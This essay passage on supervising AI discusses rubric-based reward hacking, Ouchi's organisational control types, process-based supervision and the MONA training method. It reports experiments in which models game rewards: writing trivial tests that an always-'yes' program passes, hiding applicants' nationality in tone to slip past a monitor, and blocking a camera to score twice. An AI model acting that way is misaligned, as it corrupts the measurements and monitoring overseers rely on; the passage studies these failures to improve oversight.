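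The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The grader was either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the better but more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies also graded the answers with the same rubrics, but their verdicts weren't used in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three of these models rejected.

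| Grader | Agreement with outside judges before training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training began, the grader, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited only about 10 percent of the medical criteria. Those errors mattered more during training, which rewarded the kinds of answer that triggered them. The scores it gave kept rising while the outside judges' scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with this grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The training score was at or near its highest at the end, so anyone watching only that score would have kept training.

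The two graders made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They sometimes credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, read in a claim that the answer never made, or accepted something that was merely on topic.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They gave the trained model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. If a model is learning what good answers contain, that likelihood should rise. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores.

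A better grader can't make up for a poor rubric. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including things, so longer answers with more claims probably had an advantage. The judges were also AI models, so human readers might disagree with them. On individual criteria, though, the outside judges agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

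A model can gain marks by announcing that its answer is correct. In a test reported in *OPD Before RL* (2026), researchers searched for answers containing such claims and had a language model regrade them, with instructions to give no credit for the claims alone. The mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Stricter grading in general may explain part of the fall, but the original scores were clearly a poor guide to quality. At one point in training, all eight of the model's answers got full marks on 41 percent of the questions, so the rubric could not separate better answers from worse ones on those questions.

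*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a simple way to think about these failures:

grader's score = true quality + bias + noise

The grader's biases include a preference for long answers, flattery and claims of correctness. Suppose a plain answer has a true quality of 8 and gains nothing from bias, while a padded answer has a true quality of 6 and gains 3. The grader scores them 8 and 9, so training moves the model towards the padded answer. Averaging 1,000 grades for each answer would remove the noise but leave the bias.

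*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a partial remedy: hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't rely on the same weak criteria throughout. Hiding 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best. It raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3 percent on one outside benchmark and up to 7 percent on another. The method takes little effort, but it can't add useful criteria that are missing from the rubric.

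### Is checking easier than doing?

AI graders depend on Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation. Part of the intuition behind it comes from problems such as factoring 8,051, where an answer is easier to check than to find. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP, the class of problems with easily checked solutions, are far harder to solve than to check. But these problems were selected for being easy to check, so they can't show that checking is easier in general.

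In some cases, judging a result is much harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that halts (eventually stops running), such as one that prints "hello". But mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

People who delegate work can choose what to accept. Suppose a customer asks for a program that halts and receives one that halts only if some unsolved conjecture is false. The customer doesn't have to settle the conjecture, and can return the program and ask for a simpler one. Some work is impossible to check, but in ordinary delegation nobody has to accept it.

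Returning work doesn't help when a program has a hidden flaw. The reviewer has to rule out every possible flaw because a dishonest author needs only one. As Leike suggests, a second AI system can help by pointing out flaws for people to confirm. For example, a person who could never find a security hole in a million lines of code can still watch an attack on it succeed. If the second system reports no flaws, people still have to decide whether it would have found and reported any that existed.

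How much checking is enough depends on how much harm a missed flaw could do. Suppose a system plants one flaw in each of 20 programs, and reviewers have a 90 percent chance of catching each flaw, independent of the others. They are almost certain to catch at least one and learn that the system is untrustworthy. But they have only a 12 percent chance of catching all 20, which may be good enough for a company's expenses software but not for a nuclear power station.

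### Watching the work

Managers had to choose between judging results and judging methods long before AI. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the management scholar William Ouchi sorts jobs by whether anyone can measure the results and whether anyone understands how the work produces them.

| | People understand how the work produces results | People don't understand it |
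|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Apollo moon programme: judge either | Fashion boutique: judge the results |
| Results are hard to measure | Tin-can factory: watch the work | Research laboratory: can judge neither |

In a can factory, if every worker and machine follows the right steps, the cans will be good even if nobody inspects them. Most assembly work is like this. In a boutique, nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but the owner can compare the sales, profit margins and markdowns of the buyers who choose them. Superhuman Go is like the boutique, because people can see the result but can't follow the moves.

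In a research laboratory, nobody can write rules that lead to a discovery, and a discovery may take 10, 20 or even 50 years to prove its worth. According to Ouchi, companies deal with this by hiring people whose long training has given them the right values, and by keeping up customs such as seminars and publication. He calls this *clan* control. When nobody can tell how well people are performing, clan control works only if their goals hardly differ from the organisation's. People often don't know whether an AI system meets this condition.

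Ouchi's table sorts examples, and he offers no data on how well each kind of control works. But it helps explain why superhuman Go was harmless. Professionals could explain much of one another's play, and AlphaGo moved the game from the left column towards the right. People could still judge the result by counting the points. An AI system that designed pension policy by methods no economist could follow would also move its job to the right, but in the bottom row, where people could judge neither the results nor the methods.

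The result of the Apollo programme was easy to judge, because the capsule would either get to the moon and back or not. Ouchi says that managers in such a case will still watch the work, with hundreds of ground controllers following every step, because even one failure would be too serious. So people sometimes have good reason to check the work before the result is in, even when the result will be easy to judge.

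### Supervising each step

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) applies similar reasoning to AI. Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, distinguishes two ways to build a system. In a process-based system, people divide a task into steps they understand and supervise each one. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts everything together to improve a final result. (Ought's "outcome" is closer to what the terms above call a score.)

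Ought's main example is the James Webb Space Telescope. In April 2022, before the telescope had sent back its first full images, engineers correctly expected it to work. They had no record of similar telescopes to go on, but they understood each part and the plan for unfolding them in space. Ought also describes how someone might find out whether iron supplements are good for them by searching for studies, discarding those that weren't randomised or whose participants were very different from them, and combining the rest. People can judge whether each step is sensible without waiting for the person's health to change.

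Ought gives two reasons to prefer this approach. People can use it for tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy, where results are scarce or arrive too late. And a system that isn't trained on a final measurement has no incentive to tamper with it.

Checking a plan step by step can still miss errors. If a plan has 50 steps and each has an independent 1 percent chance of containing an error that the reviewer misses, the chance that every step is sound is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. Steps that are sound separately can also fail together, as Simon warned about the architect's house.

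Ought acknowledges a bigger problem, which is that outcome-based systems have tended to perform better. Early vision and language programs had separate parts with clear roles, but systems trained as a whole later outperformed them by a wide margin. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, appears to have a part that models the game. But DeepMind trained all its parts together to predict good moves, so that part needn't represent anything a person would recognise. Ought expects strong pressure to train most systems this way, because it nearly always improves whichever metric people are tracking.

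A commenter on Ought's post suggests that people's limited time might be better spent specifying the desired result than supervising many small steps. That seems right for porting Bun, which had more than 60,000 tests, but not for a 30-year forecast, which can't be scored until the 30 years have passed, however carefully people define the score.

### Rewarding one step at a time

In *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned ex ante approval into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. They focused on multi-step tricks, in which an early action makes a later reward easier to get.

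Suppose a task has two steps, with rewards r₁ and r₂. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the first action to make r₁ + r₂ as large as possible, so it can learn to use the first step to set up the second. In MONA, training chooses the first action to maximise

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be later on. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

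In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another language model graded the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed.

Imagine that the problem is to tell whether a number is prime. Ten varied tests might earn 1 for correctness, but the program might then pass only six of them and earn 0.6, for a total of 1.6. If all ten tests use prime numbers, they are still correct and earn 1. A program that always answers "yes" then passes them all, for a total of 2. Ordinary training prefers the second approach. MONA's first step earns 1 either way, so training has no reason to favour the easy tests. (The grade for the tests serves as the approval here.)

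Over ten runs of each method, the systems behaved much as this example suggests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer and programs that did little more than return that answer. It earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same grader, which never detected the trick. The setting was artificial, however, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

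A second experiment shows why the overseer must not look at results. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject it using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and identical finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged this. MONA prevented it, but the hidden signals returned when the overseer's opinion was replaced with the result of a trial run in which a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision.

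MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that simply contains the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, because they think the dangers are still limited and developers should try closer monitoring first. They also write that AlphaGo's move 37 would be hard or impossible to find with MONA, since no human overseer would have foreseen its value.

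### What people give up either way

Silver and Sutton would regard losing move 37 as a serious defect. As Byrnes points out, they welcome the prospect of AI finding strategies that people don't understand, while Silver's colleagues who developed MONA see that as a danger. Byrnes says with regret that MONA is too limiting and that really powerful AI will probably need long-term goals.

If people approve an AI system's actions in advance, they lose the benefit of anything the system has learned about the consequences that they don't know. This loss grows as the system becomes more capable, and developers who accept it may fall behind those who don't. Rewarding results instead lets people use all of the system's knowledge, but it also gives the system a reason to take control of the measurements.

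Farquhar and colleagues built a tiny example of the second problem. A simulated agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every move. A camera monitored the hole, and the task ended when it detected a box going in. An agent trained to look only one step ahead, with guidance from an overseer, delivered one box as intended. Agents that planned further ahead used a box to block the camera's view, then pushed both boxes into the hole and collected 2 points. The second box was worth up to about 100 extra moves. People could see everything the agent did, but with just the camera and the score, they would have known only that it was doing unusually well.

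The right choice depends on how much harm a bad plan can do. Suppose that plans people understand are worth 6 on average. An AI system also proposes plans nobody understands, and a share g of these are brilliant and worth 10, while the rest do harm of size L. Accepting them pays on average when 10g − L(1 − g) is greater than 6, which means

g > (6 + L) / (10 + L)

In a practice game of Go, a bad plan does no harm beyond the game, so L is about 0 and only 60 percent of the strange plans need to be brilliant. The required share rises to 80 percent if a bad plan does as much harm as a brilliant one does good, and to 99.6 percent if it does 100 times as much harm (L = 1,000). Farquhar and colleagues note that move 37 was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. When the reward is not perfectly specified, a strange plan with a high score may be a discovery or may exploit a mistake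 in the score, and people can't count on being able to tell which. They would therefore have trouble estimating g, the share of strange plans that are brilliant.

People can combine the two methods, as in a business adviser that Ought describes. People first use AI tools to examine possible plans and approve several that look about equally good. A predictor that nobody understands then chooses among them. The predictor's extra knowledge still helps, and a wrong or manipulated prediction can only lead to a plan that people had already found acceptable. But the predictor could never pick a plan like move 37, because nobody would have approved it.
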